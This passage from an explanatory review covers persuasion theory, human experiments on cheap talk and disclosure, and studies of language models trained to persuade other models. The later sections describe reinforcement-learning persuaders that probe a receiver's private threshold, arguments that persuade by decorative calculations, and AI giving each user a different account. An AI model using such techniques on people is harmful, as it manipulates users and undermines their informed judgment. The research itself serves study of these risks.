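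The prosecutor prefers a judge who overreacts, but other senders can prefer a receiver who underreacts. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two updating rules in a broad class can be ranked for the sender across all problems. In their example, Abe investigates a venture for his manager. She will drop it if its prospects look poor, put Abe in charge if they look fairly good, and put his colleague Bob in charge if she is more than 80 percent sure of success. Abe therefore has to avoid convincing her too thoroughly. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, he can give her stronger evidence without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3.

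A sender has to learn which errors its audience makes before it can exploit them. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to persuade simulated judges in cases from London's historical criminal court. Models trained against judges with varied updating rules shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian judges.

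### Choices that are only roughly best

A receiver may also have the right belief but choose a slightly suboptimal action. Her direct loss is small. If she always picks an action whose expected payoff is within δ of the best, her overall expected payoff is at most δ below what perfect choices would bring, and so at most δ below the prior payoff.

The sender can lose more, because its best rule leaves the receiver almost indifferent. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give the example of a seller with one good apple in every three. The buyer wants an apple only if it is more likely good than bad. If the seller calls every good apple and 49.9 percent of the bad ones "probably good", the buyer will buy almost two-thirds of the time. But if the buyer thinks that 32 percent of apples are good instead of 33.3, the buyer never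 buys.

A cautious sender has to leave a margin for such errors. Suppose the judge may choose either verdict when their expected payoffs differ by no more than 0.1. A prosecutor who fears that the judge will acquit in those cases must make her more than 55 percent sure of guilt, and she is then right about 75 times in 100. A prosecutor who knows that she will convict in those cases needs to make her only 45 percent sure, and she is then right about 63 times in 100. The judge's errors therefore hurt her if the prosecutor can predict them and help her if he can't.

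It can be hard for the sender to leave the right margin for error. Yang and Zhang show that recommending an action may bring the sender only half of what a subtler rule would. They give fast methods for finding the best rule when there are few states or few actions, and prove that no fast method finds it in every case unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly (P = NP).

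### Searching for persuasive facts

A sender with many true facts also has to decide which ones to show. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, asks whether some selection of the sender's facts would raise the receiver's belief in a claim above a given threshold. This is hard to determine because each fact can change what the others mean. For example, a suspect's fingerprints on a safe look incriminating until the receiver learns that he installed it.

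Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is *NP-complete*. Checking one selection is quick, because it takes a single conditional probability. But a method that quickly found a persuasive selection in every case would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. The published proof mistakenly treats sets that have no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The theorem is still true, which can be shown by comparison with *set cover*, a standard NP-complete problem. Suppose each fact rules out some innocent explanations but also one of many equally likely ways the defendant could be guilty, and one further innocent explanation survives whatever the prosecutor reveals. To keep guilt likely enough, he must rule out all the other innocent explanations using only a limited number of facts. Deciding whether he can do this is the set cover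 problem.

Wojtowicz suggests that this asymmetry helps explain why people accept other people's arguments even when all the facts are public, and why persuasion has employed so many skilled people. Cheaper computing could let one sender search far more selections than a team of lawyers could. But computing power alone adds little to an exhaustive search, because each extra fact doubles the number of selections. Trying every selection from 20 facts takes about a million checks, and from 40 facts about a trillion, so a sender with a thousand times more computing power can handle only about ten more facts. A better search method could matter much more.

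The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary persuasion is hard. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy when each fact is a number and higher numbers favor the claim. A sender also doesn't need a method that works for every set of facts, or the best selection in any particular case. So we can't use the theorem to estimate how large an advantage an AI would have over a human persuader, and it doesn't protect receivers from either.

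The receiver in this model also updates on the facts as if the sender had not selected them. To allow for the selection, she would have to work out which facts the sender would have shown if the claim were false, which means solving the sender's problem for each set of facts it might have had. The buyers who faced dealers with a single test report could do this in their heads. A person who faces a much more capable sender may be unable to, even if she knows exactly what it wants. She can still give the facts less weight, or none.

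### When a group decides

In "Persuading Voters" (Alonso and Câmara 2016), a politician who controls public information can make a majority of voters worse off, even though every voter is rational.

In a simple example, the mayor of a town with three districts wants to build a road. The road will give two districts a gain of 1 each and the third a loss of 3, and each district is equally likely to be the loser. Without further information, a voter has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of losing 3, for an expected payoff of −1/3. Everyone therefore votes against the road and gets 0.

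The mayor now commissions an honest study that shows which district will lose. The two winning districts vote for the road, and it passes. This happens whichever district is the loser, so before the study every voter has an expected payoff of −1/3 and would prefer that the study not take place, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake. A voter who could decide alone would gain from the same study. She would block the road whenever her own district was going to lose, so her expected payoff would be 2/3. But under majority rule, the other two voters can pass the road even when her district loses.

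Requiring unanimity would prevent this kind of harm, but it doesn't always protect the group. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, the jurors had to be unanimous to convict, and the defense lawyer's talk still left all of them worse off in some cases.

A sender who can speak to receivers separately has a further advantage when the receivers interpret data differently. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give their fund investor, Pat, a more optimistic friend named Oscar, who thinks that 40 percent of funds are good. By Oscar's default account, good and bad funds are both 64 percent likely to have high returns. The most favorable account he will accept is that all good funds and 40 percent of bad ones have high returns. Pat accepts this account too, but it leaves him only 38 percent sure that the fund is good, which is too unsure to invest. The account that persuades Pat fits the data too poorly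 for Oscar to accept. The broker can therefore sell to both in private but not through a public newsletter. An AI that holds a separate conversation with each user can likewise give each one a different account.

### Does Bayesian persuasion fit AI?

Critics of applying Bayesian persuasion to AI advisers point out that the model requires a list of possible states in advance, and nobody can list everything that might matter about the world. For a narrow question, the list need only cover the relevant considerations, though even that may be too much in practice. Some results need only a coarser list. For example, the ceiling on how often a sender can succeed, p/t, requires only two kinds of case, those where the action is right for the receiver and those where it is wrong. But the receiver must still judge how often the AI would send a given message in each kind of case, and possibilities that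 never occurred to her may affect the answer.

Another objection is that an AI might affect people in ways other than Bayesian updating. This seems right, and no theorem about Bayesian receivers answers it. The models in this section cover some of these ways, such as credulity, overreaction and double counting. They don't cover an AI that changes what a person wants, or one that finds an error nobody has described. The argument about underreaction is more robust, because it holds for any sender and whatever the reason the receiver updates too little.

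Critics also note that economists take the sender's aims as given, whereas an AI's designers choose its rewards. Designers could heavily penalize an AI that withholds the state. It would be harder to make the AI report the state truthfully, which Bayesian persuasion assumes. The theory can still help designers choose the reward. Suppose the AI's reward is 1 minus the squared error in the user's probability for some event. When the user holds a correct posterior μ, the average reward is 1 − μ(1 − μ). This function is strictly convex in μ, so the AI does best to reveal everything. It also has no reason to lie, since its reward is highest when the user is certain of the truth.

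But whoever gives this reward must eventually learn the truth. That is feasible for a weather forecast but much harder for advice on whether to marry or go to war. If the designers instead reward the AI for the user's approval, it has the same incentives as the prosecutor, except that it is rewarded for approval rather than convictions. Even a well-chosen reward helps only if training produces an AI that pursues it.

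## Laboratory and field tests with human senders and receivers

Experiments mostly confirm the direction of the effects the theories predict. Senders convey less as their interests move away from the receiver's, and commitment changes how much they reveal in the predicted direction. However, the predicted amounts are often wrong, and receivers repeatedly believe cheap talk too readily and infer too little from silence. In one experiment, receivers earned less than they would have by ignoring every message.

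### Turning commitment up and down

Fréchette and colleagues ran their game in the laboratory, varying both commitment and the freedom to lie. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A receiver who ignores all messages guesses blue and is right two times in three. The sender's problem is almost the same as the prosecutor's, with a prior of one third instead of 0.3 and the same threshold of one half.

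Each round has three stages.

1. The sender publicly sets a rule, using sliders to choose how often each color will lead to the message "red", the message "blue" or no message.
2. The sender learns the color and can secretly change the rule for it.
3. The receiver, who has seen only the public rule, states a guess for every message that might arrive.

The degree of commitment, which is the chance that the message comes from the public rule, was 20, 80 or 100 percent. At 100 percent there was no second stage. Senders could lie in half of the treatments and could only tell the truth or stay silent in the other half.

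The subjects were 384 New York University undergraduates. Each played in one of the six treatments and kept the same role for 25 rounds, changing partners at random and seeing the full result after every round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, after players had time to learn the game. To measure how much information senders gave, the researchers used the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses that a perfect Bayesian receiver would have made. This correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing useful and 1 if they always reveal the color.

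| Commitment | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the correlation in the predicted direction under both rules, but by less than predicted. Raising commitment from 20 to 100 percent produced 68 percent of the predicted rise when senders could lie, and only 26 percent of the predicted fall when they could not. In theory, a ban on lying makes no difference under full commitment, but in the laboratory it more than doubled the correlation, from 0.34 to 0.77. Fréchette and colleagues see this as a new argument for making it harder for senders to misreport what they know.

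The secret revisions show why senders need a way to commit to their announced rules. At 80 percent commitment, senders who could lie announced rules with an average correlation of 0.43, then secretly switched to rules with a correlation of 0.02. For senders who could not lie, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Many of them had announced that they would stay silent about some red balls, but when they saw a red ball, they wanted to prove it was red.

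### Senders who ignore their own commitment

In the 80 percent treatment that allowed lying, 46 percent of senders' strategies were close to the theoretical best. Another 30 percent amounted to saying "red" whatever the color, both in public and in secret. That makes sense for a sender who isn't held to a rule, but it is a bad rule to announce, because the receiver can see that the message carries no information and so should guess blue.

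When senders could not lie, 33 percent of their strategies disclosed the ball's color whenever it was red and sent no message when it was blue. No message then implies blue, so a Bayesian receiver always learns the color and guesses red one time in three. Under the sender's best strategy, the receiver would have guessed red 60 percent of the time.

Fréchette and colleagues use the term *commitment blindness* for senders setting the public rule as if nothing bound them to it. This reduces information when senders can lie and increases it when they cannot, and the results differ from the theory in the same way at high commitment. A distaste for lying would not explain both differences, because it would make senders who can lie more informative than predicted, not less. When the researchers simulated the full-commitment treatments with the types of sender they had observed and random mistakes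 on both sides, they reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap between the two rules.

The experiment does not show why some senders behaved this way. They may have misunderstood how commitment works or misjudged the receivers. They may also have decided what to do after seeing the ball and then used the same plan for the public rule.

### How receivers used what they saw

Receivers took the degree of commitment into account. When senders could lie and the message was "red", receivers under full commitment guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the public rule made red the more likely color than if it did not. With 20 percent commitment, the difference was 6 points. Receivers apparently understood that a rule is less useful for interpreting the message when the sender will probably abandon it.

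In *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) looked more closely at individual receivers in a simpler version with full commitment and two messages. Nearly nine in ten receivers made more than 80 percent of their guesses as if they had a fixed threshold for guessing red. But only a quarter had a threshold within 5 percentage points of a Bayesian's, and the others demanded too much or too little evidence.

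The literal message also affected receivers' guesses. When red was at least 50 percent likely, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent of the time if it was "blue". A Bayesian receiver would consider only the probability. In the treatment closest to cheap talk, with 20 percent commitment and lying allowed, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian threshold was too easily persuaded.

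Because real receivers vary and make unpredictable mistakes, a sender does better in practice by leaving a margin for error than by following the theoretically best rule. The theoretical rule calls half of the blue balls red, which leaves a receiver who hears "red" exactly 50 percent sure that the ball is red, and many people do not act on that. From receivers' actual responses, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable rule has a correlation of 0.60. This corresponds to calling about 37 percent of blue balls red, so that a receiver who hears "red" is about 57 percent sure.

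A stricter receiver also gets better evidence, as the argument about standards of proof predicts. In another treatment, a correct guess of red paid the receiver only 67 cents, which raised the threshold for guessing red to 75 percent. Fréchette and colleagues compared a Bayesian receiver's average posterior for red when the ball was red with the average when it was blue. The gap rose from 0.30 at the ordinary threshold to 0.42 at the higher one, but the theory predicted a much larger increase, from 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders kept using rules that would have persuaded a Bayesian at the old threshold but not at the new one.

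Like the judge, a receiver who faces the sender's theoretically optimal rule earns no more than by acting on the prior alone. When senders had full commitment and could lie, receivers' guesses had a correlation of 0.22 with the ball's color. At that correlation, a receiver does better than always guessing blue only if they guess red less than about 28 percent of the time.

### Too much truth and too much trust

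Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. The sender sees a secret number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and can report any of these numbers. The receiver then chooses an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earns 110 points for matching the secret number and fewer points the further the action is from it. The sender is biased upward, with an ideal action that is higher than the secret number by a fixed amount.

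The players, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, never played with the same partner twice and learned the secret number after every round. In theory, a bias of 0.5 allows full honesty, biases of 1.2 and 2 allow only rough categories, and a bias of 4 allows only babbling.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted correlation | Observed | Message and action: predicted correlation | Observed | Receiver's payoff: predicted | Observed |
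|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

In Cai and Wang's experiment, messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, a pattern Cai and Wang call *overcommunication*. Receivers also relied on the messages more than the theory predicts.

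A receiver who ignores the sender does best by always choosing 5, which earns 71.6 points on average whatever the bias. By listening, receivers therefore earned about 30 points more than this at a bias of 0.5 and 12 points more at a bias of 2, but almost 6 points less at a bias of 4. Senders at that bias earned about 7 points more than they would have if receivers had ignored them.

Receivers at a bias of 4 earned less than the prior payoff, even though the messages contained useful information. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed that message and chose 5 would have earned about 70 points, while one who chose 3 would have earned about 80. Good's theorem requires receivers to know the senders' strategy, and the most likely explanation for the shortfall is that they did not.

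Players did not correct these mistakes with experience. In one session of 31 rounds at a bias of 4, neither the payoffs nor the correlations showed a clear trend. Some senders always told the truth, while others added the bias to the secret number. Some receivers believed every message, while others subtracted the bias. Cai and Wang could sort about three-quarters of the players into these types or more sophisticated ones.

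A receiver who subtracts 4 does well against a sender who adds 4 and badly against an honest one. Because players were matched at random, these gains and losses largely offset each other. This helps explain why average payoffs stayed close to the predictions even though players did not follow the predicted strategies.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects, in games with three and five states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* draws on a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim to summarize 25 years of evidence. Communication falls as interests diverge, but there is little or no support for the prediction that senders report rough categories. Instead, they tend to add some amount to the true number. This resembles Kartik's model of costly lying more than pure cheap talk, except that receivers do not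 discount the messages enough.

A second sender helps only in some circumstances. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders report at the same time to a receiver who did not know their biases. Both senders exaggerated increasingly as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Lai, Lim and Wang tested advice about several issues and found that receivers could extract more information from two senders than from one. It helped if each sender shared the receiver's interests on the issue they advised on. Players were less likely to reach full revelation when it depended on the receiver holding implausible beliefs after unexpected messages, which was also the theoretical objection to such equilibria.

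### Silence that receivers do not hold against the sender

In Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for closer guesses, and senders earn more for higher ones. Players switched roles at random over 45 rounds, so they knew from experience that senders could not lie, but receivers did not learn the number after a round in which the sender said nothing. With complete unraveling, senders would report every number of 2 or higher.

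| Number | Reported at New York University (212 students) | Reported at Harvard (120 students and others) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 41% | 43% |
| 3 | 89% | 78% |
| 4 | over 97% | 93% |
| 5 | over 97% | 93% |

Senders reported high numbers almost as often as predicted, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. In the New York sessions, the unreported numbers averaged 1.58, while receivers guessed 2.02 on average after silence. With guesses that high, a sender with a 2 gained nothing by reporting it. About 18 percent of the guesses after silence were 3, the number a receiver would choose if silence carried no information. Guessing 3 instead of 1.5, the best guess, lowered the receiver's payoff by about 26 points, while guessing 2 lowered it by less than 3 points.

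These receivers still did much better than if they had ignored the senders. A receiver who believed every report and always guessed 3 after silence would have earned about 97 points per round, compared with 81 for ignoring the senders. Senders reported the number in about two-thirds of rounds, and every report was true. Being naive therefore hurt receivers less than in the cheap-talk game with a bias of 4, where trusting receivers acted on exaggerated numbers.

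Receivers seem to have understood roughly how senders behaved without working out what it meant for their own guesses. Players at Harvard estimated how often senders had reported each number, typically answering 20 percent for a 2 and 50 percent for a 3. If they had applied Bayes' rule to their own estimates, they would have guessed about 0.35 lower than they usually did. In another test, 38 people guessed a number that they themselves had withheld in an earlier round, and their guesses were still 0.34 too high on average.

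Individual receivers were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between people, so random mistakes do not explain the high guesses. Kindness toward senders does not explain them either, because guesses rose when they no longer affected a sender's earnings. Some receivers may therefore have been guessing low to punish silence. In their 2021 article, Jin and colleagues report that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

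Regular feedback nearly eliminated the problem. In a version where 34 players learned the true number after every round, senders reported 85 percent of 2s and every higher number over the last ten rounds. Receivers guessed 1.23 on average when the sender stayed silent. Cai and Wang's players also learned the truth after every round, but they did not improve. Silence may be easier to learn about because it nearly always means a low number. How much a receiver should discount a cheap-talk message depends on whether the sender is honest or exaggerates, and a receiver who meets a new sender every round cannot tell which.

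In the 2015 version, Jin and colleagues also tested information that a regulator could publish. After 45 rounds, they showed 34 players how often senders had reported and withheld each number. The reporting rate for 2s then rose from about 45 to 74 percent. Showing players only the average reported number slightly worsened their guesses. These groups were small, and repeated feedback is the only remedy mentioned in the abstract of the 2021 article, so the evidence for publishing disclosure rates is weaker than the evidence for repeated feedback.

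Senders sometimes expect more skepticism than receivers show. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. These senders revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to distrust a partial disclosure, but receivers did not become more skeptical.

### Nutrition labels, hygiene grades and rankings

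Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete outside the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues cite two studies that document failures of unraveling, Mathios (2000) on food nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grade cards. Shoppers and diners rarely get the feedback that helped players in the laboratory. Jin and colleagues note that someone who eats a salad dressing with no nutrition label would have trouble telling that it was unhealthy.

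In some markets, the highest-rated sellers are less likely to disclose their ratings than some lower-rated ones. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a study by Luca and Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also describes a study by Bederson and colleagues, who found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones disclosed theirs to stand out from lower-rated restaurants.

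This differs from the laboratory, where senders almost always reported the highest numbers. One explanation is *countersignaling*, in which the highest-quality sellers stay silent to distinguish themselves from average ones, which are eager to disclose. A customer who assumed that every silent restaurant was bad would then be wrong about some of the best.

Disclosure costs and sellers' reluctance to collect evidence may also explain silence in real markets. Customers may already know the quality from other sources, and some sellers keep quiet about good results because disclosing them now would make later silence look suspicious. Jin and colleagues removed all of these reasons from their experiment, and senders still withheld low numbers. Poor inference by receivers is therefore enough to prevent full disclosure, but the experiment cannot show how much of the silence in any particular market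 is due to poor inference. As field evidence of poor inference, Jin and colleagues cite Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), who found that moviegoers underestimate how bad a sign it is when a studio releases a film without showing it to critics first.

### How much a more capable sender could gain

Players in these experiments had little money at stake. In the study by Fréchette and colleagues, they earned about $37 on average for a session of about 100 minutes, including a $10 show-up fee. Their messages were single numbers, colors or silence, and senders and receivers came from the same groups. Such experiments can identify typical mistakes and show which way behavior moves when the rules change. They are less useful for estimating what a much more capable sender could achieve, because the games leave little room for skill.

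In the disclosure game, the sender chooses only whether to report the number. The typical human sender almost never made a costly mistake, so a better sender would have gained very little. Jin and colleagues also had 34 receivers play against a computer, after telling them that it would report the number whenever doing so maximized its earnings. The computer reported 57 percent of 2s, close to the human rate. Knowing that they faced an optimizing sender hardly changed the receivers' guesses, which fell by 0.10, a difference that could be due to chance.

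In the ball game with full commitment and lying allowed, a better sender would have revealed more. The most profitable rule had a correlation of 0.60, while actual senders averaged 0.34, partly because some announced rules that could not persuade anyone. In the cheap-talk game, a better sender could exploit receivers who believed what they heard, but could still send only one of five numbers. None of these senders could search thousands of facts for the most persuasive ones or adapt an argument to a particular listener.

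## Language models playing the sender

Language models can draw on far more facts than the people in these experiments and can rewrite an argument for each listener. Models that are only prompted to play the sender in a cheap-talk game reveal much more information than equilibrium theory predicts. Even small models get noticeably better at persuading a simulated receiver when researchers train them to do it.

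### Messages that reveal almost everything

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the roofer's part in Crawford and Sobel's example. Each model saw the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and sent one short message. One prompt only described the game, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. Including some later variants, the researchers collected 39,569 messages.

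Instead of a second player, the researchers used a *decoder*, a statistical program that learns to predict the state from a model's messages. They divided the range of states into 20 equal bands and measured information as the share by which the messages reduce uncertainty about which band contains the state. Babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1.

| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information the models revealed | Sender's loss in that equilibrium | Sender's typical loss observed |
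|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages. The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but the amount stayed high throughout. Telling them to maximize their payoffs made almost no difference.

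Most messages were bare numbers equal to the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a roof that is 30 percent rotten, a model would typically send "0.42". A sender would do this if it expected the receiver to take its number at face value. This strategy is not an equilibrium, because a homeowner who knows it can subtract 0.12 and learn the truth, and a roofer who expects this correction would exaggerate more.

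The models reported the state plus the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports across the three prompts were within 0.002 of that sum. But the prompts asked only for "one short message", so "0.42" might be a candid recommendation about how much of the roof to replace or a false claim about how much is rotten.

Revealing the state was also the models' most profitable strategy. The study's receiver is a decoder that adapts to whatever rule a model follows, as if the model had publicly committed to it, and a roofer who can commit does best to reveal everything. The experiment therefore can't separate a model that is inclined to be open from one that is good at maximizing its payoff.

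### What the models could do with a hint

In one variant, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. They badly misread the replies in their original analysis because their decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from that number to the state. This worked for bare numbers, but in this variant the models wrote some messages like "Interval 7" and others like "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the decoder treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale.

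At a bias of 0.01, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's messages named an interval from the seven-interval equilibrium, correct to six decimal places. Yet the decoder's results showed only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. The researchers then changed the decoder to treat each message format separately, reading a stated interval as its midpoint and a bare label as a category. The new results showed six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. Separately, a mistake in the original counting method had kept it from finding more than two intervals in any data.

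The researchers also checked, without any fitting, whether each message stated an interval that belonged to the equilibrium and contained the true state. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 passed in 20 to 64 percent. The four models that don't reason at length before answering never passed.

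These models may have calculated the intervals or recalled a standard formula from their training data. To investigate, the researchers gave them an interval count that was too high by two, and no equilibrium has that many intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes detected the error. No other model named one in more than 2 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false count and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

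Without the hint, none of the models used the equilibrium strategy, although the reasoning models usually understood the payoffs. When asked for each side's ideal action, these models gave both correctly in 91 percent of tests. With the hint, the sender's own loss rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Some models can therefore be vague in the way the theory describes, but they have done so only where it increased their own loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest next testing a setting in which vagueness benefits the sender.

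### Algorithms that learn only from payoffs

Simpler learning algorithms show what happens when only the payoff shapes a sender's messages. They start with no language and no training in honesty, try different messages, and gradually repeat the ones that bring higher payoffs. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated two such algorithms, a sender and a receiver, in Crawford and Sobel's game. The pair converged to equilibrium, and their communication became less informative as the bias grew.

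In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a sender that learns while the receiver always responds optimally. If both want the same thing, informative communication develops even when the messages mean nothing at the start. If their interests differ, play keeps cycling without settling down, and the messages remain highly informative. The roofer's spiral of exaggeration suggests how this could happen, since at each step the homeowner can still work out roughly how much of the roof is rotten.

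A sender can thus reveal a great deal without any inclination to be honest. How much it reveals also depends on how quickly the receiver adjusts, which the static theory does not model.

### Changing another model's stance

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) measured how far one model can shift another's opinion. They took controversial claims from collections of human arguments and online debates. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, chose a stance on each claim from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support), and the sender tried to raise that score. The table shows the average rise across 475 cases.

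| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The most capable models persuaded best, and most of their advantage appeared only after several rounds. Size alone explains little of this advantage, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did barely better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The best senders tested date from early 2025, so newer models might do considerably better.

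Cheng and You base their framework on Bayesian persuasion, but their senders write arguments without being bound to a rule that the receiver knows. The scores also don't measure whether the receiver moved toward the truth. Bayes plausibility implies that the beliefs of a receiver who reasons correctly shouldn't rise on average across a representative set of claims. An average rise of more than a point may therefore be a sign of overreaction, but it isn't proof, because a stance is an action rather than a belief, and the claims may have had better support than the receiver first assumed.

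The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as a sender. They rewarded it for raising the score of the same Llama receiver, then tested it on that receiver and two others. The table gives the average rise after three rounds with the first of two training methods. Both methods gave similar results.

| Receiver | Small sender before training | Small sender after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
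|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training helped with all three receivers, so the sender had learned more than how to persuade one particular receiver. With the Llama receiver, the trained sender did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter model but much worse than DeepSeek-R1. The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the training. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. After a single message from DeepSeek-R1, Mistral's score rose by 1.48 and Llama's by 0.23.

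Forty-five people read 149 of the Llama receiver's conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and judged whether its decisions were sensible. They found its changes of stance generally reasonable in direction and size. Nobody tried to persuade these people, so their ratings can't show how much the same messages would change a human reader's stance.

### Calculations as evidence and as decoration

He and colleagues found a 98 percent acceptance rate for a persuader that announced its odds of lying and showed its calculations. That rate includes acceptances that were the wrong decision. If the proposals were a fair mix of good and bad ones, then under the ceiling on persuasion a Bayesian receiver could accept that many only if its prior was already within about 2 percent of its threshold.

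A follow-up test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver suggests why the calculations worked so well. It compared correct calculations with wrong ones in the same format, and with others that kept the numbers but changed what they referred to, which made them irrelevant to the decision.

| Calculations in the message | Accepted by receivers told about Bayesian persuasion | Accepted by other receivers |
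|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 47% |
| Wrong | 56% | 26% |

Receivers evidently noticed wrong arithmetic, but irrelevant arithmetic persuaded them almost as well as the real calculations. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority may account for more of the effect than correct reasoning does. They can't say exactly how much each contributes, because the irrelevant version also kept the chain of calculation intact. In a separate test, some of the 25 AI researchers who compared messages said that the calculations added authority even when they hadn't fully checked them.

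A small model can easily learn this way of persuading. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 1,700 successful messages from DeepSeek-V3.1. When the persuader had the priors and payoffs, acceptance of its proposals rose from 51 to 95 percent. Small models were also the easiest receivers to persuade, and tended to accept proposals without much reasoning.

### Rewarding each change in belief

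When a persuader is rewarded only at the end of a conversation, it is hard to tell which of its messages helped. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring the receiver's beliefs throughout the conversation. The receiver is a language model with a hidden profile that describes, for instance, how much it trusts the persuader and why it resists.

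1. The persuader sends a message, and the receiver replies in character.
2. The researchers copy the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands the receiver's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the receiver has become more open to the proposal.
3. They read off the probabilities that the receiver model gives to "yes" and "no", then discard the copy. The persuader earns a reward if the answers have become more favorable since the last turn.
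4. At the end, the persuader gets 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection, adjusted by another model's score for its strategy.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the same model trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models without this training. Outright rejections did not become less common, and the gain came mostly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. A version trained only to improve the receiver's answers won full acceptance 19.2 percent of the time, because it made receivers more open but its training gave it little incentive to press for a commitment.

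The trained persuader began about 80 percent of its conversations with an open question about the receiver's concerns, then discussed concrete plans and asked for a decision. Nobody had instructed it to follow these stages. In game-theoretic terms, it was learning the receiver's private threshold before choosing what to say. A receiver who answers such questions loses the kind of protection that random costs gave the judge.

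The persuader's skill carried over to receivers not used in its training. In a smaller set of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from the training receiver 52 percent of the time, from GPT-5.6 Luna 75 percent and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people.

### Ability and inclination

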